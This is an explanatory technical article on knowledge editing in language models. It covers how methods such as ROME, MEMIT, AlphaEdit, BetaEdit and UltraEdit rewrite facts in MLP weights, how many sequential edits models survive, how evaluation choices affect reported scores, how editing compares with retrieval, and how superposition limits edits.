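# Which limits on editing a neural network's weights come from current tools, and which are fundamental

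## What is weight editing, and what would make a limit on it fundamental?

Weight editing is the practice of changing what a trained neural network does by altering its stored numbers directly, instead of training it further. Typically, a language model gives an out-of-date answer, and an engineer wants to replace that one answer without paying for a new model. Current methods can do this, but the edits often change unrelated behaviour, interfere with one another, and fade or damage the model as they accumulate. Better methods will fix some of these problems. Others may come from the network or the task itself, in which case no method can fix them.

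### Weights, activations and features

A neural network takes a list of numbers (a vector) as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a grid of stored numbers (a matrix), then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The stored numbers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers computed along the way, called activations, depend on the input. The architecture determines the number and size of the layers and how they connect, and the weights determine the rest. Together they fully specify what the network does on every input, which is the starting point of *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024).

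Most research on editing concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of layer $l$ on token $i$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

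Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block is a small two-matrix network that works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to a running sum called the residual stream, so changing one matrix in an early layer alters the input to every layer after it.

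Many editing methods change the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, which maps a vector $k$, the key, to $Wk$, the value. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W$, so the output for $k$ becomes $Wk + \Delta Wk$. The edit also changes the output for every other key $k'$ unless $\Delta W k' = 0$.

A network usually represents a property of the input, such as the text being in French, as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. Researchers call such a property a feature. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

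### Editing, fine-tuning and retraining

Training uses gradient descent, which measures the network's error on a batch of examples, computes which way to adjust each weight to reduce that error, makes the adjustments, and repeats this many times. Retraining means running this process again, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. Fine-tuning is a shorter run on fewer examples. An editor computes or reasons out a change and writes it into the weights without a training run.

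People use "weight editing" in broader and narrower senses. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses a broader one, listing fine-tuning as one of several editing algorithms. The narrower sense excludes gradient descent on task data, which suits the question of what anyone can do to a network without retraining it. Several well-known editing methods are borderline cases under this definition.

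ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a single fact, first uses gradient descent to find a target vector, an output of the MLP block that would make the model give the new answer. The weights stay fixed during this search. A formula then gives the change to the weight matrix that makes the block produce that vector. MEND, another editor, is a trained network that converts the fine-tuning gradient for one example into a weight change. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed more than seven hours to train MEND on one dataset, after which ten edits took about half a second.

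Editing with task vectors is even closer to training, because each vector comes from a fine-tuning run. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a task vector. They then edit models by adding, negating or combining these vectors.

In the newest borderline case, a language model does the editing. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspect other networks' weights and rewrite some of them, but did not let it write training loops. As Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) point out in *WeightBench*, an agent that may run the edited network as often as it likes can still find a good edit by trial and error. Their benchmark for this kind of editing therefore counts and penalizes each permitted run of the network. Such editing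 differs from retraining in degree, by how much example data and how many trial runs went into the change. Any claim about limits should specify these amounts, because a thousand examples may remove an obstacle that an editor with no data would face.

### Four tests of an edit

Suppose a model answers "Trinity College" when asked which university Watts Humphrey attended, and the edit should change the answer to "University of Michigan". This example comes from Yao and colleagues, and the two middle questions in the table extend it.

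| Test | Question to the edited model | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generalisation | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | University of Michigan |
| Locality | What university did Oscar Wilde attend? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Ann Arbor |

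Reliability is the share of edits that work on the exact prompt used for the edit, and generalisation is the share that also work on a paraphrase of it. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model gives the same answer as the old one, so an edit that also corrected an unrelated mistake would lower the score. Portability is the share of inferences from the new fact that the edited model gets right.

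An editing method can pass one test and fail another. Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, using a dataset of deliberately false facts. Plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.9% on reliability but 1% on locality, because nearly every answer about a neighbouring subject changed as well. ROME scored 99.8% and 93.6%. But on one-step inferences like the Ann Arbor question, the model answered only about half correctly after ROME edits and about one in nine after MEND edits.

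Portability is also the hardest of the four to define. If an edit changes Humphrey's university, the city where he lived as a student should change too, but his nationality should not. The edit request doesn't specify whether the model should keep the fact that he once lived in Ireland, and careful people could disagree about it. Some failures on this test may therefore be due more to an incomplete request than to a poor editor.

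*WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds retention as a criterion for sequential editing, where one model receives many edits in turn. Earlier edits must survive later ones unless a later edit is meant to override them. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adds the quality of freely generated text as a criterion, since some edited models repeat themselves or produce the edited answer whenever the subject comes up.

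### The reachability argument

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a network's weights. Suppose that somebody retrains a network of the same shape and obtains weights $\theta'$ with the desired behaviour. Then $\delta = \theta' - \theta$ is an edit, because

$$\theta + \delta = \theta + (\theta' - \theta) = \theta'.$$

Adding $\delta$ to the present network's weights gives exactly the retrained network. This holds for any $\theta'$, even one that no training run would have found. So in principle, an editor can give the network any ability that a network of this shape could have. Task vectors use the same identity in practice, since adding the whole difference to the original model gives back the fine-tuned model.

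One might object that such an edit replaces everything and is an edit in name only. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, offer a partial answer. They study changes of low rank, meaning changes to a matrix that act along only a few independent directions. For fully connected networks they proved, under mild conditions, that such changes (together with new bias terms) can turn any frozen network into any smaller target network, provided that

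$$\text{rank} \geq \text{width} \times \frac{\text{depth of the target}}{\text{depth of the frozen network}}.$$

With a width of 1,000, eight frozen layers and a two-layer target, a rank of 250 is enough. For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the hidden state) is enough to match any target of the same size. That is a large edit, since a half-rank change to a square matrix, stored as two factors, takes as many numbers as the matrix itself. But the theorem covers the worst case, where the target is unrelated to the starting network. Correcting one fact should need a much lower rank.

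There is also more than one $\delta$ for any target. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such symmetries. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! equivalent orderings, and an editor can aim for any of them. This also means that the raw difference in weights between two separately trained networks may come mostly from neuron order and reveal little about how their behaviour differs.

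The argument gives no way to compute $\delta$ without $\theta'$, and anyone who already has $\theta'$ doesn't need the edit. It also doesn't guarantee that the edit will be local, since a retrained network may differ from the old one on thousands of unrelated questions. And it doesn't apply to anything that no network of that shape can do. Marasini and colleagues encountered the first problem when they built reference solutions for their 42 tasks. For half of the tasks, the solution relied on access that the competing agents lacked, such as gradient fitting on sample prompts. Such a solution proves that a good edit exists, but an agent with only the weights may have no way to find one.

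### Four kinds of limit

For a requested change, let $S$ be the set of all weight settings of the given architecture that pass the four tests to some agreed tolerance. An edit can fail for four reasons.

$S$ may be empty, in which case no network of that architecture and size has both the new behaviour and all the old behaviour that locality protects. The limit then comes from the network's design, and only a larger or differently built network would remove it.

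$S$ may have members, but none close to $\theta$, or none that differ from $\theta$ only in the weights the editor is allowed to change. This limit depends on the particular trained weights, since another training run on the same architecture might have left the fact easy to change. The limit also doesn't apply, at least in principle, to an editor that can rewrite the whole network.

Limits of information and computation can prevent an editor from finding a suitable edit even when one is possible. The editor may lack the facts that the edit should install, examples that would reveal a side effect, or enough computing time for the search.

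The remaining limits come from the tool. In these cases, a good edit exists and the editor has everything required to find it, but the formula or the code produces a different edit.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the tool or is fundamental. A single edit with ROME sometimes wrecked a model. Hu and colleagues saw abrupt jumps in the size of the weights when editing certain facts, and attributed them to ROME editing the same layer every time. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the collapses to the published code, which computed the key in two different ways within one equation. Using the same key throughout stopped the sudden collapses and raised the combined score after 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J from 57.5 to 80.2. Both explanations attribute the sudden failures to the tool, but both groups also saw a slower decline that remained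 once those failures were gone. Hu and colleagues suspect that edits disrupt superposition, which would make the decline partly a limit of the trained weights, but they did not test this.

ROME's formula needs the inverse of a matrix, and when Yao and colleagues applied it to OPT-13B, the matrix had no inverse. ROME's reliability was 22% on that model, compared with 99% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. This case fits two kinds of limit, because the obstacle lay in OPT-13B's weights but affected only editors that rely on the inversion.

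Whether an edit is "impossible" can also depend on the constraints placed on it. Marasini and colleagues class an edit as infeasible if it requires knowledge that the base model never had, under a tight limit on how much of the network may change. By the reachability argument, a network of the same shape may well exist that contains that knowledge, but the limit on changes and the editor's lack of information rule the edit out. Three Claude models did about as well as chance when asked to tell infeasible edits from difficult ones.

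### Every editor, or one class of editors?

A limit is contingent if a better editing method could remove it without changing the network's architecture or size. A fundamental limit holds for every editing method, given stated assumptions about the network or the task. To tell which kind a limit is, one can check whether the argument for it covers all editing methods or only one class of them.

Zeng and Lee supply a clean example. Take a network with no non-linear functions, so that its $L$ layers multiply out to a single matrix, and let $E$ be the difference between the target matrix and that product. If an editor may change each layer by a matrix of rank at most $R$, then, under a mild condition on the matrices, the smallest error it can achieve is

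$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E),$$

where $\sigma_j$ stands for the $j$-th largest singular value, a measure of how strongly a matrix acts along its $j$-th most important direction. With one layer and a rank-one change, the error left over is $\sigma_2(E)$. No ingenuity gets below it. But the bound falls as the permitted rank rises, and it reaches zero once $RL$ equals the rank of $E$. It is a strict limit on low-rank editors and no limit on editing in general.

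A harder case is Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, who present their result as a fundamental limitation of editing weights. They start from the observation that activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one eight-billion-weight Llama model, the strongest direction in a layer exceeded the weakest by a factor of more than a million. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the shift relative to the usual signal there is

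$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

with $n$ the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ the singular value for that direction. Where $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a slight disturbance swamps the normal signal. If successive edits all push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

The formula is sound, but it constrains only edits that have some of their effect in the weak directions, and the analysis assumes that each edit is small. It would not limit a method that avoided those directions, or one that made a large, coordinated change, as retraining does. Measurements by Ren and colleagues are consistent with this. Greater distortion went with lower reliability for ROME (a correlation of −0.86) and its successor MEMIT (−0.96), but for a later method, AlphaEdit, the correlation was a statistically insignificant −0.20. AlphaEdit also left mathematical reasoning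 almost intact after 100 edits. Its edits seldom carried over to inferences, but this argument does not explain that failure. Ren and colleagues caution against reading their results as a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

An argument that a limit applies to every editing method has to start from something the choice of method can't change, such as the number of weights and the precision with which the hardware stores them, or the information available to whoever makes the edit.

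## How do current editors rewrite a fact, and how many edits can a model take?

The best-known editors treat one matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table and rewrite an entry in it. ROME does this with a single formula. Most later methods keep the formula and add terms that protect more of the table's existing entries.

### The matrix as a memory

The second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, takes as input a key $k$, which is the output of the block's first matrix and non-linear function. In Llama-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, $W$ maps keys with 11,008 entries to values with 4,096 entries.

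Suppose that $W$ stores $n$ associations. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. Perfect recall would mean $WK = V$. If the keys all had length one and stood at right angles to each other, $W = VK^\top$ would achieve it. With more keys than a key has entries, some of them must overlap, and in general the matrix can only come close. The best fit, in the least-squares sense, satisfies

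$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The matrix $C$ records how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Nobody has a list of what a model has stored, so editors estimate $C$ from the keys that ordinary text produces, typically with 100,000 samples. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) reports that this takes about 56 hours for Llama-3-8B on one A100 GPU.

ROME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that returns the target value $v^*$ for the key $k$ and otherwise fits the old associations as well as possible. The solution is

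$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

Here $k$ is the key of the fact to be changed, which ROME reads at the last token of the subject ("Humphrey" in "Watts Humphrey"), and $v^*$ is the target value, which gradient descent found beforehand. The column vector $\Lambda$ is the difference between $v^*$ and the old value, scaled so that $W'k$ equals $v^*$ exactly.

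The formula follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers. The best $W'$ satisfies $W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector of multipliers for the constraint. Subtracting $WC = VK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^\top$, and multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives the update.

A small example shows why ROME's update uses $C^{-1}$. Suppose keys have two entries and $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so the mean square of the first entry across ordinary keys is 100 times that of the second. For a fact with the key $k = (1, 1)$, the vector $C^{-1}k$ is $(0.01, 1)$. The edit then changes the output for an unrelated key $(1, 0)$ by about 1% as much as for the edited key, and the output for $(0, 1)$ by about 99% as much. ROME therefore has little effect on most other keys, but it can greatly change the outputs for the few that lie mainly in the second direction.

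The evidence for which layer to edit is weaker. Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, restored the clean activations in one part of the model at a time, and looked for where this recovered the right answer. They chose early MLP blocks. But as Eskandar and colleagues point out, they restored ten consecutive layers at once and attributed the effect to the middle one. Other researchers have had better results with middle and late layers in some models. LOKI, which chooses layers separately for each fact and also protects old knowledge in a different way, improved average accuracy by up to 14%.

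### Batches and null spaces

MEMIT applies the idea to a whole batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, used layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and their target values, and let $K_0$ hold keys from ordinary text. MEMIT penalizes changes to the ordinary keys with a weight $\lambda$, which gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1.$$

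With a single fact, and $C = K_0K_0^\top$, this reduces to ROME's update with $\lambda$ added to the denominator:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{\lambda + k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

ROME always writes the full new value, while MEMIT writes a fraction that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The operator can therefore raise $\lambda$ to make edits safer, but the edits become less likely to succeed.

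MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, so it accounts for overlaps between their keys, but the basic formula keeps no record of earlier batches. Editing a thousand facts in one batch is therefore easier than editing them one at a time, which makes many published edit counts hard to compare.

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a ban. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction the ordinary keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Whatever the update $\Delta P$ contains, the output for ordinary keys then stays the same:

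$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0.$$

The null space in the method's description is the set of vectors that give zero when multiplied by $K_0^\top$. AlphaEdit also protects its own earlier edits by keeping their keys in a matrix $K_p$ and adding $K_pK_p^\top$ to the expression that the formula inverts. This makes the new update small along those keys. Researchers call this history-aware editing, and MEMIT can use it in the same way. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, edit success after 2,000 edits was zero without the history term and 95.6% with it.

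Eskandar and colleagues project each edit onto the null space of the weight matrix itself, which requires no sample text. A matrix of Llama-2's shape sends at least 6,912 independent directions to zero, which leaves plenty of room for edits. Their theorem shows that this null space contains the directions training never used, but it may also contain directions that ordinary keys use and the matrix currently ignores. An edit along those directions would change the matrix's output for those keys, so the projection doesn't guarantee that existing outputs are preserved.

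### Why the protection leaks

AlphaEdit's guarantee requires directions that no ordinary key uses. Liu and colleagues point out that real models typically have none. The matrix $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has full rank, which means that ordinary keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused when its singular value falls below a threshold such as 0.02. This makes $PK_0$ small but not zero, so every edit disturbs the old knowledge a little.

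The disturbance was measured as $\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F$, the size of the change in outputs for ordinary keys $K_0$, whose original outputs are $V_0$. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the disturbance kept growing under AlphaEdit despite its history term, and it often exceeded the disturbance from MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint.

It did slow the damage to the rest of the model, which is odd, since the term protects only earlier edits. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the size of the accumulated change. For more than one edit,

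$$\left\|\sum_t \Delta_t^{\text{history}}\right\|_F < \left\|\sum_t \Delta_t^{\text{plain}}\right\|_F.$$

The squared size of a sum of updates is the sum of their squared sizes plus a cross term for each pair. If the updates tend to point the same way, the many cross terms are positive and increase the total. The history term pushes each new update away from the directions of earlier ones, which shrinks the cross terms and slows the total's growth.

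The theorem assumes that no two updates partly cancel each other (their inner product is never negative). It also covers only the size of the change to the weights, so the evidence that a smaller change does less damage to the model is experimental. Liu and colleagues tested whether any method of shrinking updates would be enough. They doubled $\lambda$, replaced the earlier keys with random ones, and tried a method that zeroes the small entries of each update. All three slowed the growth somewhat but reduced edit success.

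BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty inside the null-space formula to limit the leak. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that the projection covers earlier edits too. On Llama-3-8B, leaving out either part reduced edit success to zero by 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, leaving out either lowered it by less than five percentage points, even after 10,000 edits. The penalty still needs tuning, because the model can collapse if it is small, and a very large one blocks the edits.

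### From dozens of edits to two million

Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B one edit at a time and found that the older methods collapsed as edits accumulated. ROME's success rate was 80% for single edits, 73% after 10, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT's was 71% after 500 edits and zero after 1,000, but in another of their runs it was zero by 500, so its exact breaking point is uncertain.

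The weights show how abrupt the collapse is. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) tracked the norm of the edited matrix in Llama-2 7B under MEMIT. The norm rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits and reached 6,307 by 500 edits.

Some of ROME's early failure may again be due to its code, since Gupta and colleagues' corrected version kept GPT-J usable through 5,000 edits. Either way, the newer results below are hard to reconcile with the claim that edits are capped at about 13, which a later section covers.

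Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, report the longest run so far. For each fact, UltraEdit runs the model forward once to get the hidden state $h$ at the answer's position, and backward once to get the gradient. It rescales both using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. With the original hidden states of a batch as the rows of $H$, and the scaled, reversed gradients as the rows of $G$, the weight change (transposed relative to the earlier formulas) is

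$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1}H^\top G.$$

The method does not run an inner search for a target value or store a list of old keys. Its success depends heavily on the rescaling. Averaged over three models and 20,000 edits, the success rate was 84.5% with rescaling and 36.2% without. When Gu and colleagues froze the running statistics, the rate dropped to 1.1%.

The table compares runs on two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. CounterFact is a collection of deliberately false facts, ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and UltraEditBench is a collection Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata. Liu and colleagues added a history term to every ROME-style method they tested, including MEMIT.

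| Method | Dataset | Edits | Facts per weight change | Edit success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | ZsRE | 50 | 1 | 2% | Ren and colleagues |
| MEMIT | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | 0% | Ren and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | 74% | Ren and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact | 5,000 | 1 | 0% | Liu and colleagues |
| MEMIT with history | CounterFact | 5,000 | 1 | 87.1% | Liu and colleagues |
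| MEMIT with history | CounterFact | 10,000 | 1 | 0% | Liu and colleagues |
| BetaEdit | CounterFact | 10,000 | 1 | 73.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | 74.3% | Gu and colleagues |
| UltraEdit | UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 100 | 83.5% | Gu and colleagues |

Batch size explains some of the spread. When AlphaEdit edited one fact at a time on ZsRE, it scored 84.2% after 5,000 edits and zero after 10,000, but in batches of 100 it still scored 74.3% after 20,000 edits. Two million edits in batches of 100 take 20,000 weight updates, only twice as many as BetaEdit made.

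How many edits a model can take depends as much on the model and dataset as on the editing method. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit failed completely on Llama-3-8B but scored 82.6% on GPT-J, close to BetaEdit's 86.0%. On ZsRE, BetaEdit scored above 92% on all three models that Liu and colleagues tested.

BetaEdit can make 10,000 edits to a model without ruining it, but the edits do some damage. After that many edits, Llama-3-8B scored 57.4% on paraphrases of the edited CounterFact prompts. Its specificity score, the share of unrelated test questions it answered correctly, fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%. General knowledge held up better, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, of 59.0 after 5,000 edits and 57.4 after 10,000.

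After 2 million edits, UltraEdit scored between 80.7% and 83.5% on the edits themselves and between 75.8% and 79.1% on paraphrases across four models. On Llama-3-8B, specificity (the score on unrelated questions) rose from 68.7% after 20,000 edits to 78.1% after 2 million. The unrelated questions in the two tests may have differed in difficulty, or the edits may have taught the model something that helped it answer them.

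Gu and colleagues tested general abilities only up to 20,000 edits, citing the cost of evaluating models at larger scales such as 2 million. At 20,000 edits, Llama-3 scored close to the unedited model on sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences, and MMLU. After 2 million edits, a model can recall most of the edited facts and answer other short factual questions, but its ability to reason or write at length is unknown.

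### How the scoring changes the result

Many editing studies score a model with teacher forcing, which feeds it the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. If the new answer is "William Walker Scranton", the test supplies "William Walker" and the model only has to add "Scranton". In actual use, the model has to produce the whole name itself and then stop. Ren and colleagues call this a leak of the answer into the test, and Yang and colleagues make the same criticism in a 2025 study.

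The test for a successful edit can also be lenient. A common rule for CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would output something else. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, scored long runs of edits to GPT2-XL by this rule and by a stricter one that requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. ROME scored 53.9% on the lenient rule and 0.5% on the strict one, while MEMIT scored 67.8% and 25.7%. A model so damaged that it ranks the two answers at random would score about 50% on the lenient rule, so a score in the fifties may mean that none of the edits worked.

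Ren and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the edited model writes its answer freely and a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judges whether the answer means the same as the target. People agreed with this judge on 96% of 250 sampled cases. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights, in runs of 1, 10 and 100 edits and on whole datasets.

Under these conditions, even single edits scored much lower than in earlier work. ROME's edit success was 57% on Llama-2 13B and 68% on Qwen3-14B, whereas Yao and colleagues had measured 99.8% on GPT-J. The models and questions also differ, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

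The newest methods have not yet been tested this way. Ren and colleagues included neither BetaEdit nor UltraEdit. Liu and colleagues require the target to be the model's most probable output, which avoids the lenient rule but is still easier to pass than a check of free text. Gu and colleagues mainly used exact matches, and the expense of using a language model as judge led them to do so only on ZsRE. The score of 83.5% after 2 million edits may therefore be higher than what a user would see.

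### Weight editing against retrieval

One can also leave the weights unchanged, store the new facts as text, and add the relevant ones to the prompt when a question comes in. Ren and colleagues compared a simple version of this, called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with the weight editors. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B after all the edits in the ZsRE dataset.

| | Unedited | AlphaEdit | SCR |
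|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2.7% | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Generalisation | 2.4% | 55.5% | 75.6% |
| Locality | 14.3% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Portability | 3.7% | 8.6% | 46.4% |

AlphaEdit was the best of the weight editors here, and most of the others scored close to zero. SCR had the highest average in every comparison of this kind, but it didn't lead on every measure. For single edits to Qwen3-14B, its reliability was 49%, compared with 68% for ROME.

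Locality in this table again measures correct answers to unrelated questions. A stricter check measured how many answers kept exactly the same wording. After the full sequence of edits, AlphaEdit left 1.3% of the answers unchanged and SCR left 46%. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook, left all of them unchanged, but its edits hardly ever carried over to paraphrases.

Retrieval slows down answering. SCR took about 1.7 seconds per question, twice as long as the edited model, while AlphaEdit took 14 seconds to make each edit but added no time to answering. Retrieval also needs a working model underneath. When Ren and colleagues gave SCR to a model that had received 100 ROME edits, it still scored zero on everything, because the model could no longer use the retrieved answers.

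Ren and colleagues attribute such collapses to distortion in the weakest directions of a layer's output, which are different from the quiet key directions that AlphaEdit uses. Their measurements give the theory mixed support. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B, the disturbance exceeded the normal signal in over 99.9% of directions in most of the layers they examined. But the figures for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit were nearly identical in most of those layers, so the size of the first disturbance can't explain why ROME fails within 50 edits while AlphaEdit lasts for more than 1,000.

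Changes in a layer's strongest directions track the collapse better. Ren and colleagues compared the ten main directions of a late layer before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Under ROME, alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, which matches the fall in edit success. Under AlphaEdit, alignment in the same model was still 0.96 after the whole dataset, so editing weights does not inevitably destroy this structure.

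### Facts that follow from the edited one

Portability measures what researchers call the ripple effects of an edit, such as the fact that Watts Humphrey spent his student years in Ann Arbor. Multi-hop questions chain two or more facts together.

Current editors have low portability even after a single edit. AlphaEdit's portability was 8.6% after the long run of edits in the table above, but it was only 10% after one edit to the same model, when its reliability was 83%. ROME and MEMIT had similar gaps after one edit, with portability of 9% and 13%. These gaps appear before edits can accumulate, so even a perfect defence against accumulation would not close them.

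UltraEdit does better on its own tests. Gu and colleagues used it to make about 17,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata. The model then correctly answered 79.6% of questions about the edited facts and 35.6% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 63.2% and 0.01% when edited with AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues give no multi-hop score for the run of 500,000 edits.

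Much of the gap comes from how these methods work. In ROME and its successors, gradient descent optimizes the target value so that one kind of prompt produces one answer. The procedure doesn't require the rest of the network to use the new fact to work out another. When answering the question about Ann Arbor, the network may also retrieve the university at a different layer or through a different token, where the old association is intact.

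Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model away from an edited fact. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's output began with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and, after some confused Frankish genealogy, settled on Clovis I. The edit had changed the model's first response, but the knowledge used in its reasoning did not fit the new fact. On this model, AlphaEdit's reliability after a sequence of edits was 46%, compared with 90% for SCR.

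Edits that describe events have the same weakness. Ren and colleagues broke events into separate facts and used AlphaEdit to edit them into Llama-3.1-8B one after another. The edited model answered 14% of the questions about the events correctly, compared with 53% for SCR, which had the description of the event in its prompt.

Weight editing accounts for only part of the shortfall. Even when SCR puts the new fact directly into the prompt, the model gets only about 46% of the implied facts on ZsRE right. An 8-billion-weight model may lack the other facts that an inference needs, or may fail to connect them. SCR's score is therefore the fair comparison for an editor on this dataset, and AlphaEdit's 8.6% is still far below it.

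### Failures that better methods have removed

Sudden collapse within the first thousand edits is a limit of particular editing methods rather than a fundamental one. AlphaEdit, BetaEdit and UltraEdit all get past that point on Llama-3 models without changing the architecture or adding weights. Liu and colleagues also modified three older methods, MEMIT and two related ones, to protect earlier edits using their null-space technique. All three remained effective through 10,000 edits on both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B.

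Better algebra has also fixed a failure in combining edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) studies how to merge edits when several institutions each edit their own copy of a model. A standard merging rule, applied to 5,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL, cut edit success from 97.1% to 79.7% and pushed up to 14% of the merged update out of the protected null space. The rule's weights were designed for MEMIT's formula and did not cancel correctly in AlphaEdit's. Using weights that matched AlphaEdit's formula kept the merged update inside the null space and restored most of the lost edit success.

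Interference between successive edits has also largely disappeared, provided that each edit concerns a different subject. BetaEdit takes its keys from the subject's last token, so different subjects give fairly distinct keys. When Liu and colleagues instead took the keys from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", success on Llama-3-8B fell to 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000. They expect similar trouble when many edits share one subject. In that case the keys overlap, so a history term can protect an old edit only by limiting the new one.

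## What does superposition do to an edit?

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and a change meant for one feature also affects others. No editing method can avoid all of this disturbance, and fairly simple algebra gives the minimum. Only experiments can determine whether the disturbance also explains why models collapse after many edits.

### Why networks pack features together

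Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives a list $x$ of $m$ feature strengths, squeezes it into $d$ numbers, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Fx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(F^\top h + b).$$

Column $F_i$ of the matrix $F$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The bias $b$ shifts each output, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero. Training penalizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

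With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they occurred less often. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

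The reason is easiest to see without the ReLU. The loss of a purely linear network behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\|F_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(F_i\cdot F_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For a linear network, squeezing in an extra feature never pays. ReLU changes the balance because it erases negative interference, and a negative bias lets it erase small positive interference as well. Overlap then does most of its harm when overlapping features are present at the same time.

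Suppose two features share one dimension and each appears independently in 10% of inputs. The network benefits from representing the second feature in the 9% of inputs where it appears alone, and the two interfere only in the 1% where both appear. If each appears in 90% of inputs, the second still appears alone in 9%, but the two interfere in 81%.

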